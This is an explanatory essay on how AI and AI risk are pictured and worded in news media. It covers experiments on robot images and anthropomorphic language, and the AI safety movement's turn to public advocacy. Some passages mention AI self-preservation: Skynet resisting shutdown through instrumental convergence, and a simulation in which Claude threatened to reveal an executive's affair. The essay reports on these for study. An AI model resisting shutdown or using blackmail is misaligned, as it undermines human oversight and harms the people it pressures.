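Generating pictures with AI tends to reproduce the problem, because the models learn from existing pictures. Adami asked ChatGPT to illustrate recent developments in AI and got a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. *Covering the News with (AI) Style* (Merler, dos Santos and Martino, 2020) describes an earlier case, in which the New York Times wanted AI-made art for a special section on AI. The team collected pictures from a web image search, trained one neural network to recognise what "AI" looks like, and trained another to draw the visual concept they had chosen. The newspaper had asked for something new, but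 the second network drew human and robot hands in handshakes, one of the oldest clichés in the field.

### Counting the pictures

The most detailed count comes from *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, a 2025 German study by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues. It examined six national newspapers and magazines, ranging from the left-wing *taz* to the conservative *Die Welt*. It covered 2019, which the German government had declared a science year devoted to AI, and the 12 months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The study included every illustrated article with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its headline or subtitle. There were 125 such articles with 150 images in the first period and 464 with 668 images in the second, for a total of 818 images.

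Three trained coders then recorded the objects in each image. One image could contain several, such as a scientist standing beside a robot. The coders agreed with each other well: on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their scores for objects and formal features ranged from 0.74 to 1. The main results, as shares of all the objects they recorded, were:

| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 44% | 45% |
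| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |
| Number of objects | 219 | 1,009 |

These percentages are shares of objects, so they understate how often a reader would see a robot. The coders found 67 robots in the second period. If each was in a different image, robots appeared in 10% of the images. The same calculation for 2019 gives about 23%, which is a large share but well short of dominance.

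Most of the humans pictured were people in the story, such as scientists, managers and artists, and their portraits were not meant to show what AI looks like. Critics of robot pictures are mainly concerned with attempts to depict AI itself, which made up 37% of objects in 2019 and 23% in 2022/23. If all the robots belong to this group, they accounted for over 40% of it in 2019 and about 30% in 2022/23. So German editors chose a robot fairly often when they tried to depict AI, and 97% of the robots in 2022/23 were humanoid.

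Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also concluded that the pictures mostly suited the articles. Only 8% of the articles on generative AI, the type that produces text or images, had a picture of a robot. Robots most often accompanied articles on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers considered this appropriate because engineers use the method in robotics. That seems generous, since people also use it to train programs that play board games, and a humanoid robot is no better a picture of those than of a chatbot. Men were 50% of the people pictured in 2019 and 62% later. The researchers called the difference too small to show a male bias, but this evidence is also open to interpretation.

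Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues summarise an automated analysis by Zhai and colleagues of news images from the website AI Topics, in which robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They also describe a conference paper by Kong, who found humans in 72% of the relevant images in The New York Times and 85% in China Daily. When those newspapers depicted AI itself, they typically used a humanoid robot. Kong's results fit the German ones quite well. Zhai's may differ because the analysis covered other years and outlets and classified images by another method.

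The German sample covers only serious print titles in one country, where editors have their own photographers and picture desks, and it leaves out websites, television and social media. The researchers looked at tabloids but found few illustrated articles on AI in them. The sample helps explain why critics have such a different impression. Dihal and Duarte printed a page of Google image results, and Cave and Dihal also used an image search. A search for "artificial intelligence" mostly returns attempts to depict AI in general, whereas a newspaper article is often about a particular person or company. Both the critics and the German researchers could therefore be right about the material they examined. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues noted in a preprint of the study that a content analysis cannot show what effect any of the pictures had.

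### Whether the coverage is negative

Some researchers coined the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, especially pictures from the film, is to blame for public worry about AI. They suspected that this belief could itself discourage AI scientists from talking to journalists. They used an automated tool to score how positive or negative the wording was in news from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites this kind of result, along with an analysis that found New York Times coverage had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic.

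Sentiment tools score words, so they can't detect a picture of the Terminator above a cheerful article. But the results do undermine the broader complaint that journalists are hostile to AI. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, had heard many computer scientists complain of relentless negativity and an obsession with killer robots. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he accepts that such articles exist but finds that most coverage follows the industry's lead. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. A later review of 30 studies also found largely positive coverage. Newspaper coverage of medical AI has been especially positive. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions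 of the public portrayal of AI* includes a count of 90 articles on AI in health, mostly British, of which 78 were positive and four negative.

Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of headlines around the world, in which most were neutral but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively in about 24% of headlines. The complaint that the press was too gloomy about AI was probably wrong in 2018 but would have been more reasonable a few years later.

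### How often the news mentions extinction

Most negative articles about AI don't mention extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from outlets in 27 countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to select the articles that described harm from AI, which left 16,312, and to sort the harms into categories. Existential risk, including loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of those articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%.

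The 7.24% excludes articles that mentioned no harm. As a share of all the articles collected, it is about 2.8%. GPT-4o's sorting was also rough, with an F1 score of only 0.60 against 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had classified by hand. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers therefore reported only the categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases, and existential risk was one of them.

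Outlets on the right, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check, mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8% for outlets on the left. With such rough sorting, this gap is weak evidence of a difference. A companion study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), is more informative about what the outlets wrote. It used 12,385 articles from six countries and a different set of categories, which GPT-4o handled much better, with an F1 of 0.90. In the category covering failures of AI systems and dangerous capabilities, American outlets on the left tended to discuss unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT whose safeguards are easy to break, while those on the right wrote about the end of humanity or a loss of control over civilisation. The researchers give examples of this contrast but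 did not count how often it occurred.

Political differences were clearer in other categories. Deliberate misuse of AI appeared in 43.1% of the articles from right-wing American outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones. Several right-wing outlets worried about a government using AI to impose left-wing views, while some left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier analysis of 7,840 articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, largely because they were more concerned that it would magnify social biases. So the outlets most hostile to AI did not necessarily write the most about extinction. A safety campaigner could find a sympathetic editor on either side, but might have to emphasize a different harm to each.

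### Does AI risk resemble *The Terminator*?

skluug collected the complaints about film robots in order to reject them. The films make sense as stories, skluug argued, for the same reason that the real risk deserves attention: people might build machines stronger than themselves that want different things. Campaigners who deny any likeness are throwing away a story that almost everybody already knows.

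Much of the argument is about motive. Harris and Piper objected to machines that hate people, but Skynet, the military computer network in the films, does not hate anyone. In the 1984 original it decides that all humans are a threat to it, and in the 1991 sequel it attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off. Safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. A system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody shuts it down, so systems with very different goals may all resist being switched off. On this point skluug is right, and critics who remember the films as being about robot malice are mistaken.

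The likeness is weaker in other respects, as skluug partly concedes. The first film is mostly about an assassin from the future. Its humans and machines are fairly evenly matched, while a superintelligent opponent might leave people no chance. Some researchers also expect a different sort of catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, described two kinds and agreed that the one in which AI systems seize influence, up to command of the armed forces, was closer to the film. Skluug does not discuss the fact that Skynet turns on people shortly after becoming self-aware, which invites the reply that computers are not conscious. The argument from instrumental convergence does not require a machine to be conscious.

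A bigger problem is that the argument is a defense of the film's story, but newspapers print only a picture. A reader who sees a metal skeleton with a gun can't tell that Skynet was protecting itself. The picture also leaves out the politicians who fund Skynet and the military that hands over decisions officers used to make. These are the responsible humans that Dihal and Duarte want illustrators to show, and the film includes them. Someone could therefore consistently agree with skluug about the film and with Yudkowsky about the illustrations.

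skluug's remaining argument is that a speaker who rejects the comparison and then describes machines wiping out humanity will sound confused or evasive. This is plausible, and a fair criticism of advocates who deny the likeness only to avoid embarrassment. The evidence that embracing the comparison would help is weaker. skluug cites asteroids as a precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord has credited two 1990s disaster films, and a comet that hit Jupiter, with helping to build political support for dealing with the asteroid threat. But the comet was real, and astronomers had a well-defined project for governments to fund. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. skluug claimed no expertise and did not test the idea on an audience.

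### Campaigners who use robots on purpose

Some campaigners use robot imagery deliberately. Stop Killer Robots, which wants an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, has a robot mascot called David Wreckham. His message is that not all robots will be as friendly as he is. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, explains that campaigners use references to popular culture to get attention and support education and advocacy.

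Officials have also put up with such imagery. When diplomats met in Vienna in April 2024 to discuss regulating these weapons, a cut-out of a metallic robot stood at the entrance, and the organisers projected a half-human, half-robot figure on the wall. This is only weak evidence against the fear that robot imagery drives serious people away, because the diplomats had already decided that the subject was worth a conference.

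Stuart Russell, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, dislikes the references to science fiction because he thinks they make these weapons look like a problem for the future, when armies are already developing and using the technology. Nadibaidze adds that most military plans involve people working with AI, often in dull areas such as logistics, and that pictures of a robot uprising make a loss of control look inevitable, when developers and commanders could choose to prevent it. Some news outlets print a picture of a killer robot with a caption explaining that killer robots do not look like this.

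## Experiments on robot pictures and human-like wording

The objections to robot pictures are predictions about how readers will react, so experiments can test them. The main experiments suggest that a single picture, or a switch from human-like to plainer wording, has little effect by itself, and that an explicit warning about AI has a larger effect. None of them tested whether a robot picture makes readers dismiss an argument about AI safety, the prediction that mattered most to advocates of respectability-first outreach.

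### Film villains beside a warning

Bingaman and colleagues came closest to testing it. Between 17 and 27 March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four texts to go with it:

- nothing further
- a progress sentence, which said that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems"
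- a warning sentence, which said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity"
- both sentences, in random order

They also randomly assigned people to one of four picture groups. The first saw no pictures. The second saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The third saw two real household robots made by SoftBank and Huawei. The fourth saw two film villains, a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* films.

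Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it altogether. The researchers reversed the scale for the ban question and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

The sentences made a small difference. Support averaged 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the warning. Only the 0.18 gap between the progress sentence and the warning was statistically significant, so the researchers could not show that either sentence changed opinion compared with no sentence.

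The pictures had no significant main effect (p = 0.25). If pictures made no difference, differences this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But the effect of the pictures did depend on the text (interaction p = 0.01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the progress sentence beside the speaker and the Siri logo, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning beside the film villains. The interaction explained about 1% of the variation in support (partial eta squared = 0.01). With this many combinations, chance alone would typically produce about half of that.

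Bingaman and colleagues think the pictures may have been too ambiguous to sway anyone without a sentence explaining how to interpret them. This fits the idea that a picture and a text have more influence when they match. Earlier experiments on climate change gave mixed results. Pictures strengthened the effect of a text in one experiment but showed no interaction with the text in another.

### Checking the numbers

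The gap of 0.48 points between the highest and lowest groups is the study's most striking result, but it is less precise than it looks. Four texts and four sets of pictures make 16 groups, with about 121 people in each. The standard deviations of the two extreme groups were 0.78 and 0.90, so the 95% margin of error for the gap is:

1.96 × √(0.78²/121 + 0.90²/121) ≈ 0.21

The gap would therefore lie between 0.27 and 0.69 if the two groups had been chosen in advance, but the researchers compared 16 groups and reported the highest and the lowest. Even if texts and pictures had no effect, the highest and lowest of 16 groups this size would differ by about 0.29 points on average, and by more than 0.40 points one time in 20. The observed gap of 0.48 is larger than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true gap is probably smaller. The two extreme groups both saw congruent pairs,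 as the theory would predict, which counts in the result's favour.

The gap also combines the effects of the sentence and the picture. Comparing people who read the same sentence gives a better idea of the picture's effect. The published averages imply that people who read the warning beside film villains scored about 0.25 points lower than everyone else who read the warning. The margin of error is about 0.2 points, and this comparison too was chosen after seeing the results.

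The absence of a main effect is also weak evidence that the pictures had no effect. Each set of pictures had about 480 viewers, and the standard deviation of individual scores was about 0.91, so the standard error of a difference between two sets is 0.91 × √(2/480), or about 0.059. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is between 0.16 and 0.17 points. The progress sentence and the warning differed by only 0.18 points, so the study could have missed an effect of the pictures that was nearly as large.

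### What the result means for the ridicule argument

People who saw the Terminator with the warning were the least favourable to AI of all 16 groups. If the picture had made them laugh off the warning, they should have scored about the same as people who had read no warning, who averaged 2.50. The result is some evidence against the concern that such pictures invite ridicule, and it fits the worry of Better Images of AI that they spread fear.

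It is only weak evidence, because support for AI does not measure how seriously people take a warning. Someone could find talk of extinction absurd and still feel a vague dislike of AI after seeing a metal skeleton. Someone else could take the warning seriously and support public funding for AI research in the hope of making AI safer, which would raise their score. The researchers did not ask whether the warning was credible, whether AI companies should test their products, or whether people wanted to hear more about the danger.

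The warning was also a single clause that "some say" AI could end humanity. It gave no reasons, so readers had little to dismiss, and a careful article by a safety researcher might have a different effect. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, when the speaker and the Siri logo were probably the AI most participants knew best. The participants were ordinary adults, not researchers or officials.

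Averages may also hide differences between people. Bingaman and colleagues checked five background characteristics and found that the effect of the pictures varied with gender, and that the interaction between picture and text varied with gender and age. They did not report which pictures affected whom, and splitting the 16 groups further leaves few people in each, so another study would need to confirm these findings.

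An earlier experiment from the same university is a reason to expect small effects. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, gave students different versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. One version described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers charging more to customers who seem depressed. A third included both, and a fourth included neither. The version with both produced stronger positive emotions, but the wording otherwise had no discernible effect on what students felt or thought about AI. Their written answers, however, suggested that they already understood AI partly through films about killer robots and threatening computers.

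The participants in these experiments had all seen killer robots before, many of them dozens of times, so showing half of them a Terminator measures only the effect of one more picture. If decades of films have shaped what people think AI is, they have done so in every group, including those who saw no picture. The experiments can therefore help an editor choose an illustration, but they are much weaker evidence on whether robot imagery has misled the public over time.

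### Human-like wording

Critics make a similar complaint about anthropomorphic language, wording such as "thinks" or "decides" that gives an AI system human traits. The linguist Emily Bender objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the system perceives things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that such complaints usually assume the wording changes what readers believe, and they set out to test that assumption.

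Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and answered more questions. The articles neutrally explained either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on services such as Netflix). Each set came in two versions with the same content. Where one version said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". To make the second version, editors replaced verbs associated with people and rewrote sentences so that people used the system as a tool instead of the system acting by itself.

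The researchers tested comprehension after each article and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. This left 815 people, of whom 718 had read one of these four packets and 97 had read a packet of warnings. The participants had therefore definitely read the material, which can't be assumed of most newspaper readers.

The wording made very little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, whether safety testing works, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI would be as good as human teachers. On loss of control, the two versions differed by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about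 7 in favour of no effect.

Dihal and Duarte argued that pictures of human-looking machines hide the people responsible for the machines, and some of the outcomes bear on this argument. Hou and colleagues described harms involving AI, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving wrong information about allergies, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Participants who read the human-like version did not shift blame from the developer to the AI system. The Bayes factors favoured no effect by 6.4 to one for the developer and 7.3 to one for the AI system. Pictures might work differently from verbs, but this is one of the few direct tests of whether making AI seem human leads people to blame companies less.

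These Bayes factors compare "no effect" with fairly large effects. For the five-point questions, the researchers assumed a real effect would typically be around half a point, which is a lot for a change of wording. They also repeated the analysis for each technology separately, assuming effects half as big. In the original analysis, 17 of the 26 comparisons favoured no effect by at least three to one, but only five did in the repeat. None switched to favouring an effect, so the basic conclusion held. But the study is much better evidence against large effects than against small ones, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter if millions of people read such wording every day.

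The finding is useful to campaigners, who often have to choose between "the model tried to avoid being shut down" and a clumsier phrase. The evidence doesn't suggest that either wording will noticeably change a reader's opinion in one sitting, though accuracy may still be a good reason to choose the clumsier one.

### Explicit warnings

The 97 people who read the packet of warnings were included to check whether any reading could change opinions within one session. The packet contained excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude, during a simulation, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

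These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and less confident in safety testing, by 0.32 points. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 for the first result and 37 for the second. The readers' views on who is responsible for harm from AI did not clearly change, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues obtained these results by comparing the same 97 people before and after reading, with no control group. The comparison is especially problematic for safety testing and loss of control, because the researchers asked different questions about these topics the second time. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements about control, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able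 to turn advanced AI off. Agreement could easily fall because the second set was harder to accept.

The readers of the other packets provide a rough comparison, since they answered the same two sets of questions. Their average changes, in points, were:

| Packet | Humans may lose control | Safety testing works | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
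| Language models, plainer wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Agreement that humans may lose control fell in every group, but it fell least among people who read the warnings. They ended up about 0.2 points more concerned than people who read about language models, and almost 0.6 points more concerned than people who read about recommendation systems. The warnings may therefore have increased concern about losing control, and the change of questions may have hidden the increase. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, and with only 97 people who read the warnings, the 0.2-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance.

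The same comparison strengthens the other two results. Readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and more confident in safety testing. Relative to them, readers of the warnings moved by about half a point on each question. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is the most trustworthy of the three.

The warnings and the neutral articles differed in almost everything, including their topics, their sources and the people they quoted, while the two versions of each neutral packet differed only in some phrases. A bigger change tends to have a bigger effect, so these results don't show that the content of a message matters several times more than its wording. Participants were also paid to read several pages closely and gave their opinions straight afterwards. Other experiments on warnings used shorter messages and larger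 samples.

Hou and colleagues also asked all participants to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who read the warnings used more human-like wording the second time. The researchers called the evidence for this strong, but they reported a Bayes factor of 2.67, below their own threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence.

### Trust in chatbots

Making AI seem human can affect how people feel about a particular chatbot. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in Germany in August 2025. The experiments were about whether people trust AI as a source of scientific information, so the results bear only indirectly on warnings about AI.

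In the first experiment, 862 people read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Half the articles stressed progress and half stressed risks. Within each half, some articles described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some as precise and objective, and some as neither. Participants then rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale.

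Describing the chatbot in human-like or machine-like terms helped only in articles that stressed risks, although the researchers had expected it to work best in articles about progress. In the articles that stressed risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points and the human-like one by 0.28, though the second result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. Stressing progress raised trust by 0.43 points, but only when the article had no special description of the chatbot.

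Five of the six articles produced similar levels of trust, between 0.28 and 0.48 points above the sixth, which stressed risks and contained nothing reassuring about the chatbot. One positive statement about the chatbot's warmth, precision or benefits seems to have been enough to raise trust, and a second added nothing. For campaigners, this suggests that a small reassuring detail could offset a warning, though nobody has shown that this applies to warnings about catastrophe.

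The second experiment is closer to the debate about pictures. Silva Luna and colleagues had 868 people read an article on AI and labour shortages and then chat with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Half chatted with "Kai", which had a human face as its avatar and a warm style. The other half chatted with "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and kept to concise facts. People who talked to Kai rated their personal connection with the bot 0.54 points higher on a seven-point scale. But they did not trust the bot more, find it more credible or useful, or feel more inclined to use such a system again.

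Kai's name, face and conversational style all changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the picture. The answers may also be noisy. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of participants, so they loosened the rule to five or more blocks before analysing the data. Even so, the main result, that people can warm to a machine with a face without changing their minds about its reliability, is plausible.

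### Videos of real robots

A much larger study supports the claim that robot imagery gives people inflated ideas of what machines can do, although the support is weaker than it first appears. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a survey of 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States, conducted in June and July 2025. Each person watched 12 short videos of robots doing things such as stacking blocks, toasting a bagel or running on a track. Some videos were computer-generated, and in some of the real ones a person was controlling the robot remotely.

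Viewers who received no explanation recognised real footage 75% of the time but computer-generated footage only 37% of the time. When they judged whether someone was controlling the robot, they were right 52% of the time, little better than chance. In 44% of cases they overestimated the range of settings in which a robot could do its task, for instance by thinking it could work in the real world when it could work only in a laboratory. In 35% of cases they overestimated the range of tasks it could perform.

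A randomly chosen half of the participants saw captions stating whether the footage was real and whether a person was controlling the robot. Nakajima concludes that leaving out this information causes people to overestimate robots. But the captions reduced overestimation by only 1.6 percentage points for settings and 1.1 for tasks. If 44% of judgements were too generous without captions, about 42% would still have been too generous with them. Missing captions therefore explain very little of the overestimation. The improvement also disappeared when the same people later watched videos without captions.

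The captions may have had so little effect because many viewers ignored or disbelieved them. The captions stated whether a video was real, yet viewers' accuracy on that question rose by only 4.7 points. This is discouraging for news outlets that rely on captions to correct the impression given by a picture of a killer robot.

The study cannot show that computer-generated videos inflate people's expectations. Nakajima measured overestimation only for real footage, since an imaginary robot has no true abilities to compare with people's answers. The survey also had no group who watched nothing, so it is unclear whether the videos raised people's expectations or people already had high ones. The real videos all came from the Robotics & AI Institute, where Nakajima worked, which made it possible to check exactly what each robot could do. Other companies' videos might be more or less misleading.

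Overestimating a robot arm is also different from believing that AI could escape human control. A viewer might think a robot can load any dishwasher and never consider whether a software agent could copy itself to another computer. Someone who overestimates current robots might find warnings about future AI more believable, or might grow sceptical of all such claims once the robots disappoint them. Nakajima did not ask about either possibility.

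### What a test of ridicule would need

To test the ridicule argument directly, researchers could show readers the same safety article with different pictures. They should ask about amusement and fear separately, since the two reactions could cancel each other out in an average score.

Effects in this area are usually small, so experiments would need large samples. Researchers would need about 1,570 readers for each picture to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Panels of ordinary adults can supply that many people, but government officials and senior AI researchers, the audience that respectability-first advocates cared most about, are far harder to recruit. With 200 officials per picture, a study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the difference between the progress sentence and the warning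 in Bingaman and colleagues' survey.

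## The turn to the public and the arguments over it, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 several writers on the forums where AI safety researchers gather complained that the field would not speak plainly to the public. One of them, skluug, wanted campaigners to stop denying that AI risk resembles *The Terminator*. Others wrote that colleagues kept the subject out of the news because they expected blunt talk of extinction to cause panic. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI also thought that many people who had known about the risk for years had discussed it only with other insiders, and asked them to try talking to their friends and families.

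OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that a pause was not enough and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the 2015 letter, it required signatories to accept that extinction from AI was a real risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures.

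Many of the objections came from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms that AI systems already cause. Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), and nearly all critics of the pause letters complained that the letters neglected current problems. In June, at the digital rights conference RightsCon, Timnit Gebru questioned how much attention fears of extinction deserved, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Advocates of respectability-first outreach had feared ridicule, but some of the critics were angry instead.

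Politicians listened more than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests for their p(doom). Protest groups also appeared, first PauseAI and later Stop AI. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Transformer noted that they were protesting against AI companies rather than governments.

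In 2013, MIRI cut its outreach to concentrate on mathematics. It began to scale back its technical research in late 2020, according to a year-end review (MIRI, 2024), and turned to communications and governance in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists "broad public communication and policy change" as the new top priority. In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI explained that it had lost hope of anyone solving the technical problem in time, and that the public and officials had reacted to the 2023 warnings more sensibly than it had expected.

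MIRI's main audience was still policymakers and their staff, but it also wanted to reach the public because elected officials like to please their constituents. The bigger change was in tone. Several people had advised MIRI to be diplomatic and save up its credibility. It refused, partly because other organisations were already doing that and partly because it thought watered-down requests would never produce a worldwide halt. "We do not want to shift the Overton window," it wrote, "we want to shatter it." (The Overton window is the range of ideas considered politically acceptable.) It left protests to other groups.

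At least one staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and AI companies would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

MIRI's plans included a short book for general readers. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who made it.

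### Crying wolf

In June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, some people who shared the signatories' fears began to worry that the outreach had succeeded too soon. They thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits from AI and the harms that ethics researchers had predicted, but nothing close to extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look silly, and nobody would want to hear it again when the real danger arrived.

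The people who made this argument wanted campaigners to admit that nobody knew the timing, and to avoid antagonising the ethics researchers, who might later seem to have been right. They did not ask campaigners to stop. Others on the forums replied that even if superintelligence took decades, AI would be so impressive by 2033 that nobody would laugh at the earlier warnings. That is plausible, but AI that was impressive and seemed harmless could also reassure people.

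Long timelines were a reasonable premise in 2023. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take for AGI to arrive, with a median of nine years and a mean of 14.6. The premise looks weaker after the progress of 2025 and 2026. According to the International AI Safety Report, the danger the public had been warned about had not arrived by early 2026. But the argument depends on several years in which AI seems safe, and the incidents with AI agents that Axios described in September 2026 don't fit that. Someone who heard the warnings in 2023 probably has more reason to believe them now. A long stall in progress could still revive the argument, which remains a good reason not to give the public a date.

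A reader of MIRI's strategy raised a version of the problem that doesn't depend on timing. MIRI tells people that nobody will learn to control superintelligent AI soon enough. If researchers then make progress, or appear to, MIRI might lose so much credibility that people would reject its other arguments too. MIRI's side replied that it also used other arguments, and that it believed this one and ought to say so. That is a good reason to make the claim, but MIRI could still lose credibility if the claim turns out to be wrong.

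### Polarisation

The 2025 post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* collects reasons for leaving existential risk to experts and officials. Its author leaned towards that view but was not certain, and answered a list of counterarguments.

One reason is polarisation. If voters split into camps for and against AI safety, campaigners would find it harder to work with the opposing party. They would also depend on the friendly party, which might ignore dangers that did not fit its wider ideology.

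The obvious reply is that AI will become a party issue whatever campaigners do. The author doubted this at first, arguing that most polarisation comes from people outside government who profit from making others angry, and that politicians quietly cooperate on many subjects voters ignore, such as corn subsidies. The author also thought that rules against catastrophic risks might affect few people other than owners of computing equipment worth millions of dollars. But the author conceded that voters might be annoyed if a law stopped the next version of ChatGPT, and that AI had already become political without much help from campaigners.

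American politics in 2025 mostly supports that concession. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI. In August AI investors and executives backed Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to spend on supporting candidates who favoured the industry and opposing those who did not. The protest groups were still tiny, so they can hardly have caused this. But opinion had not divided firmly along party lines. That summer 99 senators voted down a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, after the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had opposed it. So keeping quiet did not keep AI out of politics, but a clumsy campaign could still lose the bipartisan support that existed.

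Campaigners can try to stay politically neutral. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group accepts anyone who agrees with its proposals, whatever their reasons, and that it must avoid the polarisation that climate campaigners ran into. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* is sceptical, asking whether campaigners who think another issue is vital would really leave it out of their platform just because one party hates it.

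### Keeping the argument accurate

Advocates can explain caveats in a meeting with 50 officials that they can't fit on a placard. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argued that it would be much harder to speak honestly and avoid demagoguery in front of a mass audience. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes two ways such advocacy could do harm. Governments might regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, which could make it harder to add rules that would prevent extinction. And officials who mainly hear how powerful AI will be might race to build it.

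Anton Leicht makes a more detailed case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before the MIRI book. He argues that the technical arguments about loss of control have never attracted a mass following, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general, who could then take over the movement. The movement would also struggle to update its demands as the best rules for AI change, because supporters tend to see a change of aim as betrayal. He says a movement organised around a legal threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for training a model would be demanding something basically unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits and count whether fewer people die, but AI safety campaigners have no similar way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

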